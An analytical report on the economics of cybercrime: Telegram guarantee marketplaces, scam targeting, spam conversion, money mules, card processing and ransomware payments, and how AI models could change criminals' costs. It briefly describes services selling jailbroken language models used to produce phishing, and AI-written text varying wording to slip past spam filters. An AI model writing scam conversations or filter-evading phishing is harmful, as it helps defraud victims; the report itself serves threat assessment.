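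Most of those listings had nothing to do with cybercrime. In *Plug and Prey?*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) added new AlphaBay records to the same data and asked which parts of a cybercrime people could buy on eight marketplaces between 2011 and 2017. They narrowed the data to about 44,000 listings and 564,000 transactions.

Their predictions come from transaction cost economics, a theory of when businesses buy something and when they make it themselves. Criminals can easily buy a product if one supplier's version is as good as another's. A booter, a service that knocks websites offline for a fee, is an example, because a cheated customer can go to a competitor. Malware written for a single customer is much harder to buy, because the customer can't easily switch suppliers halfway through and the supplier may have nobody else to sell the work to. The theory therefore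 predicts that criminals will buy booters on anonymous marketplaces but make custom malware themselves or order it from people they trust.

Van Wegberg and colleagues found suppliers for most parts of a crime, but many sold niche products with few customers. Cash-out had the most listings and the largest revenue. They put total cybercrime revenue at at least $15 million over the whole period. Sales to people running criminal businesses brought in over $8 million of this, and retail sales, such as a handful of Netflix accounts, brought in nearly $7 million. Because transactions did not grow strongly, van Wegberg and colleagues concluded that important parts of a crime remained hard to outsource.

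A random sample of 1,500 listings shows that supply was thin. About 450 (30%) offered some component of a cybercrime. The researchers sorted components into ten categories and wanted at least 20 examples of each to train their sorting software. For nine categories, including malware, hosting and botnets (networks of hijacked computers), they had to search for extra listings by hand. If the sample held fewer than 20 listings in each of those nine, the tenth category, cash-out, made up more than half of the 450. But cash-out is a broad category that appears to include wholesale batches of stolen card details and help with moving money.

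Purchases were also small, averaging $52. The 44,000 listings, some of which turned out to be drugs or luxury goods, brought in about $29 million in total. Feedback protects purchases of this size best. Criminals may have made larger deals on invitation-only markets or in sellers' own shops, which the data don't cover.

### Guarantee marketplaces on Telegram

Chinese-language guarantee marketplaces require a deposit from vendors in addition to using escrow, and they have handled far larger sums. TRM Labs' *Xinbi Marketplace Remains Active with USD 17.9 Billion in Total Volume* describes a typical deal. A vendor contacts an administrator and pays a deposit in USDT, a cryptocurrency that Tether issues and keeps at about one US dollar. The marketplace then gives the vendor a chat channel where customers can reach them.

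Once a buyer and a vendor agree on a deal, they move into a shared chat room with an administrator. The buyer's money goes into escrow, the vendor delivers, and the administrator releases the payment. If the vendor cheats, the administrator can refund the buyer, using the vendor's deposit if necessary.

With feedback alone, a ripper can return under a new identity for free, but the deposit makes them pay $1,000 each time. The deposit is also harder to fake than a reputation, because a language model can write any number of reviews under invented names but can't supply the money.

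How well a deposit protects customers depends on its size. TRM Labs reports that deposits for cybercrime services are often in the thousands of USDT, and those for laundering in the tens of thousands or more. Recorded Future found that most vendors deposit only a few hundred to a thousand. If a vendor with a $1,000 deposit persuades 30 customers to pay him $200 each outside escrow, he gains $5,000 by cheating them all, even after losing the deposit.

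Tajin Group, the fraud group that traded in usernames, claimed a deposit of 208,848 USDT. After it stopped trading on the marketplace Dabai Guarantee, it moved to another, Xinbi Guarantee, around May 2026. The marketplaces typically let a vendor use only one at a time, which presumably makes expulsion more damaging. Even so, the group complained that it could not trust its previous suppliers of payment cards.

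| Marketplace | Estimated transactions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Huione Guarantee, later renamed Haowang | At least $31 billion from 2021 | Announced its closure after Telegram banned its channels in May 2025 |
| Tudou Guarantee | $14.6 billion | Closed in early 2026 under pressure from Chinese police |
| Xinbi Guarantee | $24 billion to $36 billion from about 2022 | US sanctions, seizures and a Telegram ban in September 2026 |

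By comparison, Silk Road handled $216 million in total and AlphaBay about $1 billion, according to RUSI.

These totals are much larger than what vendors earned. When a launderer converts $1 million of stolen money, the whole million counts toward the total, although the launderer keeps only a share. Estimates of Xinbi's total also differ. US Treasury's *Treasury Cracks Down on Transnational Criminal Organization Behind Cyber Scam Operations* (2026) puts it at over $24 billion, while TRM Labs' *The US Sanctions Xinbi, One of Southeast Asia's Largest Illicit Crypto Marketplaces* (2026) puts it at more than $36 billion. The higher figure is about twice the $17 billion that TRM Labs counts as inflows, which suggests that most money was counted twice, once coming in and once going out.

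### Where the trade moved

Huione's vendors soon regrouped after the ban. Huione owned 30% of Tudou and encouraged vendors to move there. CryptoSlate's *Dark market activity on Telegram persists despite $27B Huione ban* cites Elliptic figures showing that by late June 2025 Tudou's users had more than doubled and its inflows matched Huione's old volume. crypto.news reported that Chainalysis, another blockchain analysis company, had found Huione's laundering network still operating under a new web address. A year later the US Department of Justice (2026) announced that it had seized servers and other infrastructure behind Huione Group's laundering services.

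Tudou's gains may not have lasted. TRM Labs found that Tudou's activity fell by about 74% before it shut down. However, *Telegram Hosting World's Largest Darknet Market* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a WIRED report of Elliptic's estimate that Tudou and Xinbi together still enabled close to $2 billion a month in transactions.

Xinbi gained most from its rivals' troubles. Telegram banned its channels in May 2025 too, but Xinbi created new ones, and its daily inflows had nearly doubled by late December. When asked why it had not banned the new channels, Telegram said it no longer prohibited guarantee markets because they helped Chinese users get around limits on moving money abroad. Xinbi prepared for another ban by steering users towards a separate messaging app, SafeW, and its own wallet, XinbiPay.

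While it was growing, Xinbi probably had little reason to run off with deposits. Authorities later seized two wallets that it used to collect vendors' payments, which together held $12 million. RUSI puts its trade at $35 million a day, so at an assumed fee of 0.5%, Xinbi would have earned that much in about ten weeks. It may have held more money elsewhere, but an operator who expected to last for years would have had far more to gain from honesty.

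In a September 2026 action against Xinbi Guarantee, the authorities worked with Tether to seize $52.8 million from 52 wallets, including the two that collected vendors' payments. Reddick (2026) reports in *US disrupts Xinbi Guarantee marketplace fueling the cyber scam economy* that Xinbi had more than 4,600 vendors the week before. Treasury sanctioned the marketplace and the developers of SafeW and XinbiPay, and Telegram banned it again. Elliptic said Xinbi appeared to be offline, according to Muncaster (2026) in *OFAC Sanctions Chinese Scam Platform Xinbi Guarantee*.

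A seizure like this breaks the guarantee even if the operator is honest. USDT works well for deposits because its value is stable, but Tether can freeze it at any address. Xinbi told users it would switch to USDD, a similar currency that is harder to seize. Robinson told Reddick that Xinbi would probably try to relaunch but would find it very challenging under the sanctions.

Takedowns have thus damaged particular marketplaces more than the business model. Huione's customers found similar services at Xinbi, and RUSI counts dozens of identical marketplaces ready to replace it. Positive Technologies reports that closing a forum also often leads to a better-defended successor. Vendors still lose time, deposits and sometimes their ratings with each move. Repeated takedowns should also make the remaining operators expect less time in business, which makes stealing the deposits more attractive.

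### What strangers can now buy reliably

Trade between strangers works best when the goods are standard, many sellers offer them, and the buyer can check them quickly. Currency exchange and booter rental meet all three conditions. Laundering through a guarantee marketplace is fairly reliable because the customer can count the money that comes back. Nobody has measured how often these deals fail, but scam operators are unlikely to keep sending tens of millions of dollars a day through marketplaces that lose most of it. The same marketplaces also list fake identity documents and AI deepfake tools, which a buyer can at least try out before the administrator releases the payment.

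Stolen cards and logins are less reliable, because escrow does nothing to stop resale.

Custom malware and unpublished exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) remain difficult to buy from strangers. Defects can take months to appear. An exploit also loses much of its value once other people know about it, so a seller who shows it to an arbiter risks losing that value. Criminals who need these tools do better with partners they already know.

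A newcomer has no such partners, so a model that writes working custom code may give him more uplift than one that replaces a booter. Without a model to write the code, he would probably have to buy it from a stranger whose work neither he nor an arbiter can judge.

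## Finding victims and running the operation

A newcomer whose code works still has to find people to steal from. Most of the people he contacts will never pay him anything, and pursuing each one takes time. He also has to keep servers online, answer customers and replace accounts that companies close. He would have to do all of this even if every seller in the market were honest.

### Choosing whom to pursue

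A scam email costs almost nothing to send, but when someone replies, the scammer has to spend time corresponding with them without knowing whether they will ever pay. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) treats people who reply but never pay as false positives, like healthy patients flagged by a medical test.

In Herley's model, a share d of the population is viable, meaning that the scammer makes a net gain G whenever he pursues one of them. Pursuing anyone else costs C and brings in nothing. The scammer can't see who is viable. He ends up pursuing a share tp of the viable people (the true positive rate) and a share fp of everyone else (the false positive rate). His average profit per person in the population is

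d × tp × G − (1 − d) × fp × C,

which is positive when

tp/fp > C(1 − d)/(Gd).

The left side measures how well he picks his targets. Someone who pursues everybody, or chooses at random, has a ratio of 1.

Suppose one person in 1,000 is viable, a success brings in $2,000, and a wasted pursuit costs $20 of labour. To break even, the scammer has to be about ten times as likely to pursue a viable person as anyone else. Pursuing everybody would lose him about $18 per person. If an AI model handles the correspondence and the cost of a wasted pursuit falls to $0.20, the required ratio falls to about 0.1, and pursuing everybody earns him about $1.80 per person. Pursuing everybody becomes profitable once a wasted pursuit costs less than about $2.

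The model also explains why scammers say they are from Nigeria, the question in Herley's title. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% of the emails named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country, although many people associate such stories with fraud. Herley argues that this helps the scammer. A more believable email would attract more replies, but many would come from people who ask questions and then back out. The outlandish story discourages these people from replying, so the scammer never spends any effort on them.

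A scammer with an AI model has less need for an absurd story to filter out doubtful people. If each wasted conversation costs him 20 cents, he can afford to send a plausible email and answer the many doubtful replies it attracts. Advice to watch for absurd stories and clumsy writing would then protect fewer people.

### How many more victims

In Herley's model, a scammer ranks people by how promising they look and works down the list until the next few would no longer cover the cost of attacking them. At this most profitable stopping point, the last small increase in tp divided by the last small increase in fp equals the break-even ratio, C(1 − d)/(Gd). The ratio isn't enough to predict how many victims the scammer will find.

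One of Herley's example rankings puts a randomly chosen viable person above a randomly chosen non-viable person 90% of the time. The table applies his formula to that ranking. Each row assumes a gain of $2,000 and a population large enough to contain 1,000 viable people.

| Viable people | Cost of a wasted pursuit | Break-even tp/fp | Victims | Other people pursued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | $20 | 10 | 358 | 14,800 |
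| 1 in 1,000 | $0.20 | 0.1 | 985 | 642,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $20 | 1,000 | 2 | 120 |
| 1 in 100,000 | $0.20 | 10 | 358 | 1.48 million |

If one person in 1,000 is a viable target, the number of victims less than triples when the cost of conversation falls a hundredfold, because the scammer was already finding the easiest third. If one in 100,000 is viable, the same cut raises the number of victims from two to 358. Cheaper conversation therefore matters most for scams that hardly anyone falls for, which used to be too expensive to attempt.

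Herley also finds that people are safer when they are vulnerable to different tricks. In one of his examples, a scammer's most profitable strategy reaches 34% of viable targets when the same scam works on all of them, but only about 2% when they are split into 20 groups that each need a different scam. If pursuing a target costs a hundredth as much, the same calculation for the 20 groups gives 68%, so variety would protect far fewer people from a scammer who could also adapt the scam to each group cheaply.

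Cheaper attempts also make small operators less likely to run out of money before their first success. Suppose each attempt costs $20 and has a 1-in-1,000 chance of success. Herley calculates a 37% chance that 1,000 attempts produce no victims, which would leave the scammer $20,000 down. Someone who starts with $10,000 has about a 60% chance of running out of money before his first success. He can't easily borrow more, and Cambridge researchers writing on Light Blue Touchpaper point out that criminals can't raise venture capital and have to invest out of profits. At $0.20 an attempt, the same $10,000 would pay for 50,000 attempts, which would produce about 50 victims on average.

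The table's last row is probably too generous to the scammer. He needs examples of viable victims to rank people well, and he has few when such victims are rare. Herley suggests that a very good ranking might take hundreds of examples. If one person in 100,000 is viable, finding 300 by random pursuit would take about 30 million attempts, which would cost $6 million even at 20 cents each. Rival scammers are unlikely to share their records.

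Guessing is risky too. Herley describes an attacker who overestimates the density of victims tenfold and the ratio of gain to cost fivefold, and who thinks his ranking is 99% accurate when it is 90%. This attacker earns nearly 7,000 times less than he expects.

### Whether the gain can be collected

The most important friction is extracting the money, and Herley counts a person as viable only if the attacker can do it. A thief who steals a banking password but can't make an irreversible transfer has wasted the effort, even though the deception worked.

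Suppose banks stop 90% of the transfers in the first example. The share of viable people falls from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000, and the required ratio at $0.20 rises from 0.1 to 1. Untargeted pursuit then only breaks even, so better fraud checks cancel most of the advantage of cheap conversation. A shortage of money mules would have a similar effect.

The model also leaves out the risk of arrest, which Herley assumes is negligible, and the fixed costs of setting up. It treats d and G as constants, although a bank that sees hundreds of similar payments will probably change its checks. It also assumes that an AI persuades people as well as the human it replaces. If the AI made half of the viable people suspicious, d would halve and the required ratio would double, but that effect is small compared with a hundredfold fall in C.

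### What 350 million emails earned

Mass email makes pursuing each target almost free. Storm, a network of hijacked computers, sent the almost 350 million spam emails that led to 28 recorded sales. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, ran eight of the machines that relayed Storm's commands and changed the links in some of the spam to lead to a copy of the advertised online pharmacy. The copy took no payments, so they counted visits to the purchase page as sales. The $2,731.88 in revenue is what those visitors would have spent if they had all completed their orders.

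Mail servers accepted about 82.7 million of the messages, or 24%. The site had 10,522 visits, and 28 visitors went on to the purchase page, or one for every 12.4 million emails sent.

Storm's pharmacy spam earned about $7.86 per million emails. The going price for sending that many was almost $80, which Storm's operators apparently avoided by running the campaign themselves. Kanich and colleagues estimate that they saw only about 1.5% of the network, and that all of Storm's pharmacy spam brought in around $7,000 a day. A tiny success rate can therefore support a business if the business sends the emails itself.

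Better writing would have helped at only some of these stages. Many of the rejected messages went to invalid addresses or came from computers on blocklists, and more persuasive text would not have prevented either problem. Different wording could, however, help messages get past spam filters. In the researchers' test accounts at Gmail and Yahoo, fewer than one pharmacy message in 10,000 reached the inbox. Hughes and colleagues note that defenders find mass phishing by looking for repeated patterns, and that AI tools can vary the wording much more. AI-written text could therefore increase sales more by getting past filters than by being more convincing.

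The response rate also depends on what the email asks people to do. In a second campaign, Storm sent fake electronic postcards that directed people to download a program, which the researchers had replaced with a harmless one. About one recipient in 265,000 ran it, 47 times the rate at which recipients of the pharmacy emails reached the purchase page.

Kanich and colleagues warn against applying their rates to other campaigns, and the data are now 18 years old. The experiment is still valuable because it followed real recipients from when the email was sent almost to the point of payment.

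### When too many people phish

Phishers share a pool of potential victims that none of them owns, which leads to what economists call a tragedy of the commons. Each newcomer considers what he can earn and ignores what he takes from the others, so people keep joining until average earnings are barely worth the effort.

Suppose a group of potential victims loses $1 million a month to phishing, no matter how many phishers target it. With 200 phishers, each makes an average of $5,000 a month. If people are willing to do the work for $1,000 a month, more will join until there are 1,000 phishers. If AI then reduces the work so much that $250 a month is enough, the number of phishers can rise to 4,000, but together they still steal $1 million a month.

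An experiment that gave one phisher an AI model would not measure this effect. He might well earn more, but largely at the expense of other phishers, so the extra harm to victims would be much smaller than his extra income. The number of attacks would still grow, and with it the cost of filtering them and helping the people they reach.

Crowding also makes victims harder to find. Herley lists rivals joining the pool among the reasons why the density of viable targets might fall. In one of his examples, a scammer gains nine times what a wasted pursuit costs. The scammer's best strategy turns 8.2% of the population into victims if one person in ten is viable, but only 0.34% if one in 100 is. The tenfold fall in density cuts the number of victims 24-fold because the scammer also has to be more selective.

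However, this argument depends on phishers having already used up most of the pool of victims. Hughes and colleagues see signs that saturation is limiting AI-assisted schemes, but they also suggest that better translation could open new markets of victims. In a language that few scammers speak, newcomers would add to the total stolen. A new kind of scam would also start with a fresh pool until people learned to recognise it. Crowding is therefore a good reason to doubt that ten times as many phishing emails would mean ten times the losses, but it gives little reason to expect no increase.

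### Testing AI-written phishing

In 2023 Lin and colleagues studied 212 services that sold jailbroken language models and found that the services ran on only eight underlying systems. Hughes and colleagues report that Lin's team used the services to produce phishing emails and websites, and tested these on workers from Mechanical Turk, a site where people do small tasks for pay. Models, tools and safeguards have changed considerably since then.

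Tests like this may not show how well a message would work in a real campaign, because participants see it without a spam filter in the way and the test usually ends once they click or give a judgement. In the Storm campaign, only one visit in 376 led to the purchase page, so a click rate may be a poor guide to how many people would pay.

Herley's model suggests that a more convincing email may attract extra replies from people who are less likely to pay than those who would have answered a crude one. If each conversation costs the scammer $20 and a successful scam brings in $2,000, the extra replies are profitable only if more than about one in 100 succeeds. If automation cuts the cost to $0.20, the threshold falls to about one in 10,000. Better writing is therefore worth much more to a scammer who can also automate the conversation, and testing either ability alone could underestimate their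 combined effect.

A useful test of automated conversation would compare an AI model with human operators on how many targets make a payment, or a harmless substitute for one, and how much time each spends on targets who never get that far. That time determines C, which can't be worked out from the success rate alone.

Evidence from outside the laboratory is harder to interpret. Hughes and colleagues cite a comparison that found more abusive internet addresses and more reports of cryptocurrency scams after ChatGPT's release than before. Many other things changed over the same period, so this doesn't establish that AI caused the increase. Hughes and colleagues also report that scam scripts have become notably better written and translated, but they consider it unclear what effect fake audio and video have had on criminal businesses at scale.

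### The boring work

Someone also has to keep the operation running. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, draws on interviews with people who ran booters and on posts from forums and chat channels. The interviewees spent most of their time on tedious maintenance.

The largest booters rent dozens of servers, which somebody has to set up, secure and replace when a hosting company bans them. Customers need help with paying and with using the service. If the service goes down, they leave for a competitor or call the operator a scammer. Researchers found a shortage of competent people willing to manage the servers. One provider gave up after almost a year because he had "lost all motivation".

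Forums need similar work from moderators, who read posts, deal with complaints and remove spam. Some earn only around $20 a month, so replacing them with an AI model would save little money, although it might let a forum grow without recruiting more moderators. Good server managers are much scarcer, so software that does part of their job would be worth more.

Setting up and maintaining criminal software can become the product, as happened with Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins. Copies originally sold for several thousand dollars. After the source code leaked, nobody could make money by selling the program, but many would-be users still couldn't set it up, so others began to configure and maintain it for them for a monthly fee. Free code from an AI model could shift spending towards support in the same way. The comparison is imperfect, because an AI model, unlike leaked code, can often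 help with setup too.

Collier and colleagues give two reasons why criminals had automated so little of this work. Many groups lacked the skill to automate their operations. They also depended on legitimate companies, such as hosting and payment providers, which kept closing their accounts. A coding model helps with the lack of skill. It can also help rebuild a service after a ban, but it can't make a company keep a criminal as a customer, and providers are getting better at detecting abuse.

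Collier and colleagues propose that police make administrators' work even more boring, since every takedown forces them to repeat the same tedious setup and some eventually quit. If a model does the setup, takedowns are less tedious for them. Closing the accounts that a service needs would still disrupt it, because the administrator has to obtain new ones each time.

### How a criminal business grows or stalls

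*Silicon den* (Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, 2021) analyses cybercrime as a form of entrepreneurship with six stages. A new crime needs certain preconditions, and its founders must overcome barriers to entry. They then look for a way to scale up and run into bottlenecks. Whether the business keeps growing depends on how well defenders respond, and eventually it reaches a limit, for example when competitors exhaust a shared resource.

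Booters went through most of these stages. The preconditions were insecure computers and online gamers who wanted to disconnect their opponents. The main barrier was skill, which customers no longer needed once they could rent attacks. Providers grew partly by reselling one another's capacity, and one told Collier and colleagues that 70% of his capacity came from other sites. Many services therefore depended on the same administrators to manage servers, so losing a few of them could disrupt much of the market.

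AI could make many crimes easier to start without increasing their scale. Hughes and colleagues expect most new criminal ventures to fail before they grow, because they have no investors and face predatory competitors and the police. They also think the survivors take a long time to mature. A surge of beginners trying AI tools would therefore be weak evidence that losses will surge. A tool that relieved a bottleneck in an established criminal business would be more worrying, even if it brought in no newcomers.

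AI probably lowers the cost of conversation more than any other cost in this section. Conversation is almost entirely text, a scammer wastes most of it on people who never pay, and an occasional mistake loses him only one target. The hundredfold saving in the worked example is an assumption, and the saving would be smaller where human labour is already very cheap. Forum evidence from Hughes and colleagues is broadly consistent with AI helping most with conversation. They find disruption mainly in logistics and automation, especially in running fake accounts and producing approach emails and social frauds, and little in the technical side of cybercrime.

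AI probably helps next most with server administration and customer support, since much of that work is also text or code, but an error there can take a whole service offline. It helps least with hosting bans and collecting money, where the criminal needs a company to accept him or a payment to go through. In the example with one viable person in 1,000, cheaper conversation raises the amount victims are ready to send from about $716,000 to $1.97 million, so the scammer needs accounts that can receive almost three times as much.

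## Turning stolen access into money

A thief can copy a password without anyone's agreement, but he needs other people to cooperate before he gets paid. A bank has to carry out a transfer or a victim has to give in to a demand, and then somebody usually has to turn the proceeds into money the thief can spend. Any of them can refuse. Unlike the copying of a password, a transfer can also be undone, because banks can take back money they have already sent.

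### Bank transfers and money mules

Florêncio and Herley (2011) argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that a thief with the password to a bank account usually can't empty it. They start from the refunds that banks promise. In the US, Regulation E limits a consumer's liability for fraudulent electronic transfers to $50, and most banks refund the whole amount.

Florêncio and Herley infer that banks can reverse, or at least trace, nearly every transfer that needs only a password, because banks keep offering refunds for theft and stay in business. Otherwise, any customer could defraud her bank by moving her savings to a hidden account, reporting a theft and collecting the refund.

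Payments that banks can't reverse require more than a password. Someone sending money by Western Union had to appear in person, show identification and sign. A thief doesn't want to do that himself, so he sends the stolen money to a mule, who forwards it for a commission. The mule often believes this is a real job, such as "clearing agent" for a foreign firm.

Florêncio and Herley give the example of a thief who sends $9,000 to a mule. The mule keeps $900 and wires $8,100 to the thief. The bank then discovers the fraud, refunds the account holder and takes the $9,000 back from the mule.

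| | Before discovery | After discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Account holder | −$9,000 | $0 |
| Mule | +$900 | −$8,100 |
| Thief | +$8,100 | +$8,100 |

The thief gains exactly what the mule loses. If the mule can't repay the money, one of the banks has to absorb the debt.

The journalist Brian Krebs disputed the claim that mules are the main victims, pointing to small and mid-size businesses, as jabenninghoff (2012) reports in *On Money Mules and Credential Theft*. Regulation E doesn't cover these businesses. Florêncio and Herley agree that criminals often target them, and estimate that if 1% of the 1.25 million US businesses with 10 to 1,000 employees lost $10,000 each, the total would be $125 million a year. This dispute over who bears the loss doesn't affect the claim that thieves need mules, because they need them to rob businesses too.

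Business thefts also give some idea of how much money banks recover. Florêncio and Herley list five cases that Krebs reported. Thieves tried to take about $5 million in total, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. If mules kept 10% of the rest, the thieves received less than a fifth of what they tried to take. These five cases made the news, so they may not be typical.

### Are mules the bottleneck?

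Passwords were plentiful when Florêncio and Herley wrote. Researchers watched Torpig, a network of hijacked computers, collect 8,310 banking passwords in ten days, a rate of about 303,000 a year. Krebs, who said he had interviewed more than 150 mules, reported that most handled a single transfer and that each was worth slightly less than $10,000 to the gang. At one transfer per mule, using all of Torpig's passwords would have taken about 300,000 mules a year. The network equipment company Cisco suggested in 2010 that there might be as many as 10,000 stolen passwords for every available mule.

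Criminals' other options were slow or risky. Opening accounts under false names required forged documents and visits to branches with cameras, and banks soon froze accounts that received stolen money. An undated SecurityWeek article describes accomplices who flew to the US on temporary visas and opened accounts with fake passports. Gangs evidently needed accounts badly enough to pay for travel, although some bought the tickets with stolen cards.

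Stealing small amounts to avoid notice doesn't work well either. To have an even chance of taking $10,000 in 1,000 transfers of $10, a thief would need the chance of detection on each transfer to be below 0.07%.

If mules are the bottleneck, stealing more passwords hardly increases thefts. A gang with more passwords can choose richer accounts, but this doesn't help much if the gang keeps each transfer under $10,000 to avoid the report US banks had to file on larger amounts. Florêncio and Herley therefore suggest that replacing passwords with something more secure might not reduce the harm. By the same reasoning, an AI model that only collects more passwords might not increase it.

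They name fraud detection by banks as a second possible bottleneck, but their data don't separate its effect from that of a shortage of mules. A gang may leave a stolen password unused because it has no mule or because it expects the bank to stop the transfer.

The argument is also 15 years old and covers only US consumers. Many scammers now persuade victims to make the payment themselves, so refund rules for unauthorised transfers often don't apply. Some payment systems also move money within seconds, which gives banks less time to intervene. Mules can forward the money in cryptocurrency instead of going to a Western Union counter. But a scammer who takes bank transfers still needs an account to receive them.

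AI may help gangs recruit mules. A gang that gets only one transfer from each mule has to keep finding new ones, which means telling a plausible story to many strangers, most of whom will drop out. A model that reduces the work of talking to scam victims should do the same for talking to job seekers. Recruits would still need real accounts, which banks could still freeze. The shortage of mules is therefore a less dependable barrier than a bank's power to stop or reverse a payment.

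Laundering capacity has grown for criminals with the right contacts. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports estimates from Chainalysis that Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. They used nearly 1,800 active wallets, up from a handful a few years earlier. This growth doesn't show that beginners can find a money mule more easily. Sundriyal and colleagues found that the people who discuss laundering on Dread are a small group with little overlap with the rest of the forum.

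The fee figures are older. The 10% commission comes from Florêncio and Herley's example, and the range of 8% to 50% comes from cash-out services that advertised on IRC in the 2000s. Commissions also understate the cost of cashing out, since a gang that pays its mules 10% and loses half of its transfers to reversals keeps only 45% of the money.

### Card payments and the banks behind them

Stolen card numbers are easier to use than bank passwords because a thief can buy things with them. The thief then needs someone to receive the goods and someone to buy them. SecurityWeek describes accomplices crossing borders just to pick up items that gangs had bought with stolen cards. The shop or the bank can stop the order before delivery. If the cardholder disputes the charge later, one of the two usually loses the money.

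A criminal can instead pose as a shop and charge stolen cards directly. This requires a merchant account, which a bank provides so that a business can accept cards. The bank or the card network can close the account or withhold the money.

Research on spam shows how few banks may be willing to provide such accounts. In a 2011 study, researchers collected nearly a billion links from spam, visited more than 6 million of them, and studied the online shops that sold medicines, software and imitation luxury goods. Customers paid with their own cards rather than stolen ones, but the shops still needed merchant accounts. The researchers placed 120 orders and received payment details for 76 of them. Only 13 banks appeared in those records, and three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods that the spam advertised.

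Other parts of the business were also concentrated, and one company had registered almost 40% of the advertised web addresses. But a spammer could replace an address for less than $1 and rent a new server almost at once. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and the companies that arranged the accounts withheld some of the money in case of problems. The researchers concluded that payment was the most promising place to intervene because the shops had the fewest alternatives there.

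Software companies and card networks soon tested the idea of attacking a business through its payments. Krebs on Security (2012) reports that one software company pursued the merchant accounts of shops that sold pirated programs, including other companies' programs. Stefan Savage, one of the researchers, said this had nearly shut down the trade. A couple of sales programmes survived by dropping that company's products. In mid-2011 Visa also classified sales of medicines as high-risk, and banks began to fine the shops. McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues studied the strategy in more detail in *Priceless*.

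An investigator has to buy something from a shop to find out which bank serves it. McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing* describes how payment processors adapted by building filters that blocked these test purchases but let real customers pay, and by sharing lists of suspected investigators. Taking card payments therefore gets harder for criminals when somebody keeps making test purchases and filing complaints, and probably gets easier when they stop.

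An AI model can design online shops much faster than people can, but each shop still needs a way to accept payments. Criminals running shops that deliver nothing would find this harder than the spam shops' operators did, because their customers would dispute the charges. Most of the spam shops did deliver, and the researchers received 49 of the 56 orders that went through.

### Ransom and extortion

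In extortion, the victim sends the payment, so the extortionist doesn't have to get it past anyone. Victims usually pay in cryptocurrency, and no bank can reverse those payments, so the extortionist doesn't need a mule to receive the ransom. But the victim has to agree to pay, and most victims now refuse.

This may partly depend on what the criminal is selling. Ransomware groups that encrypt files sell a key to unlock them, and the victim can check that the key works by asking the group to unlock a few files first. Groups that only steal files sell a promise to delete them, and nobody can check that they did. A victim who pays for that promise is in a worse position than the buyer of a stolen login, who can at least try it.

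Criminals have repeatedly broken their promise to delete stolen data. Coveware, which advises victims of extortion, describes one case in *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026). Police action against the ransomware group LockBit in February 2024 revealed that the group had kept data it had promised to delete. Coveware notes that many professionals had recommended paying because LockBit seemed to have a strong financial reason to keep its word. LockBit's reputation didn't protect the victims who paid, because nobody could see the cheating for years.

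An extortionist who is paid to delete stolen data can't guarantee that nobody else has a copy, even if they delete their own. In June 2026 a group called Icarus stole millions of customer records from the software company Klue. Someone reportedly paid to have the records deleted, but a different criminal group turned out to have samples of the data and the names of the affected companies.

Leaked chat logs from another extortion group, Silent Ransom, similarly identified several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret, according to Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026). The group steals files without encrypting anything, mostly by deceiving staff over the phone. Its members have sometimes walked into law offices posing as IT support.

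Stealing data without encrypting it saves attackers a lot of work, but victims have become less willing to pay for silence. The group CL0P buys an unpublished exploit for widely used business software, takes data from as many organisations as it can, and extorts each one separately. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that almost 25% of victims paid in the first such campaign, in 2021. CL0P reportedly spent a few hundred thousand dollars on the exploit and used it against more than 100 organisations, so it probably earned tens of millions. By the second quarter of 2026, only 15% of Coveware's clients who faced data theft without encryption paid. Coveware now expects some groups to return to encryption, which brings in money more predictably.

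Coveware reports that nearly 80% of incidents in the third quarter of 2026 ended without a payment. The payment rate rose slightly, but within the usual variation. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* cites Coveware's figure for a year earlier, when 23% of victims paid. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) gives a similar rate for GuidePoint Security's clients, down from 50% a year before, but that figure is based on only 29 cases.

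Some other figures are much higher. In Sophos' survey *State of Ransomware 2026*, 48% of victims whose data was encrypted paid the ransom. Sophos' rate covers only attacks that reached encryption, while Coveware's also includes victims whose files the attackers only copied. The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* gives a rate of 28% from Chainalysis, which tracks payments on public blockchains. The Defiant's *Ransomware Payments Topped $800 Million in 2025* cites a Chainalysis median payment of nearly $60,000.

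| Source and period | Victims who paid | Median payment | Average payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, 2025 | 28% | Nearly $60,000 | – |
| Coveware clients, third quarter of 2025 | 23% | $140,000 | $376,941 |
| Coveware clients, second quarter of 2026 | Record low (15% for data theft alone) | $150,000 | $1,880,612 |
| Coveware clients, third quarter of 2026 | Just over 20% | $400,000 | $1,025,278 |
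| GuidePoint clients, third quarter of 2026 | Just under 21% | – | $321,000 |
| Sophos survey, 2026 | 48% of those with encrypted data | $769,000 | – |

The typical payment varies more than tenfold between sources, mostly because they cover different victims. A small business that pays $5,000 leaves a trace on the blockchain but is unlikely to hire a negotiator. The averages also fluctuate because a few large payments dominate them. Coveware attributes the high average in the second quarter of 2026 to a few unusually large payments, some from law firms that Silent Ransom had targeted.

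### More attacks, but not more income

Chainalysis counted 50% more claimed ransomware attacks in 2025 than in 2024, and about $820 million in payments in 2025. Infosecurity Magazine's *Ransomware Payments Decline 8% as Attacks Surge 50%* reports a fall in income, but it compares an early figure for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. According to The Record, Chainalysis first counted $813 million for 2024 and raised this to $892 million as it identified more payments. Chainalysis expects the 2025 total to rise similarly, to about $900 million, which would make income roughly flat.

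Income per claimed attack will have fallen by almost two fifths if the total stays at $820 million, or by about a third if it reaches $900 million. Infosecurity Magazine lists better incident response and closer regulatory scrutiny among the reasons fewer victims pay.

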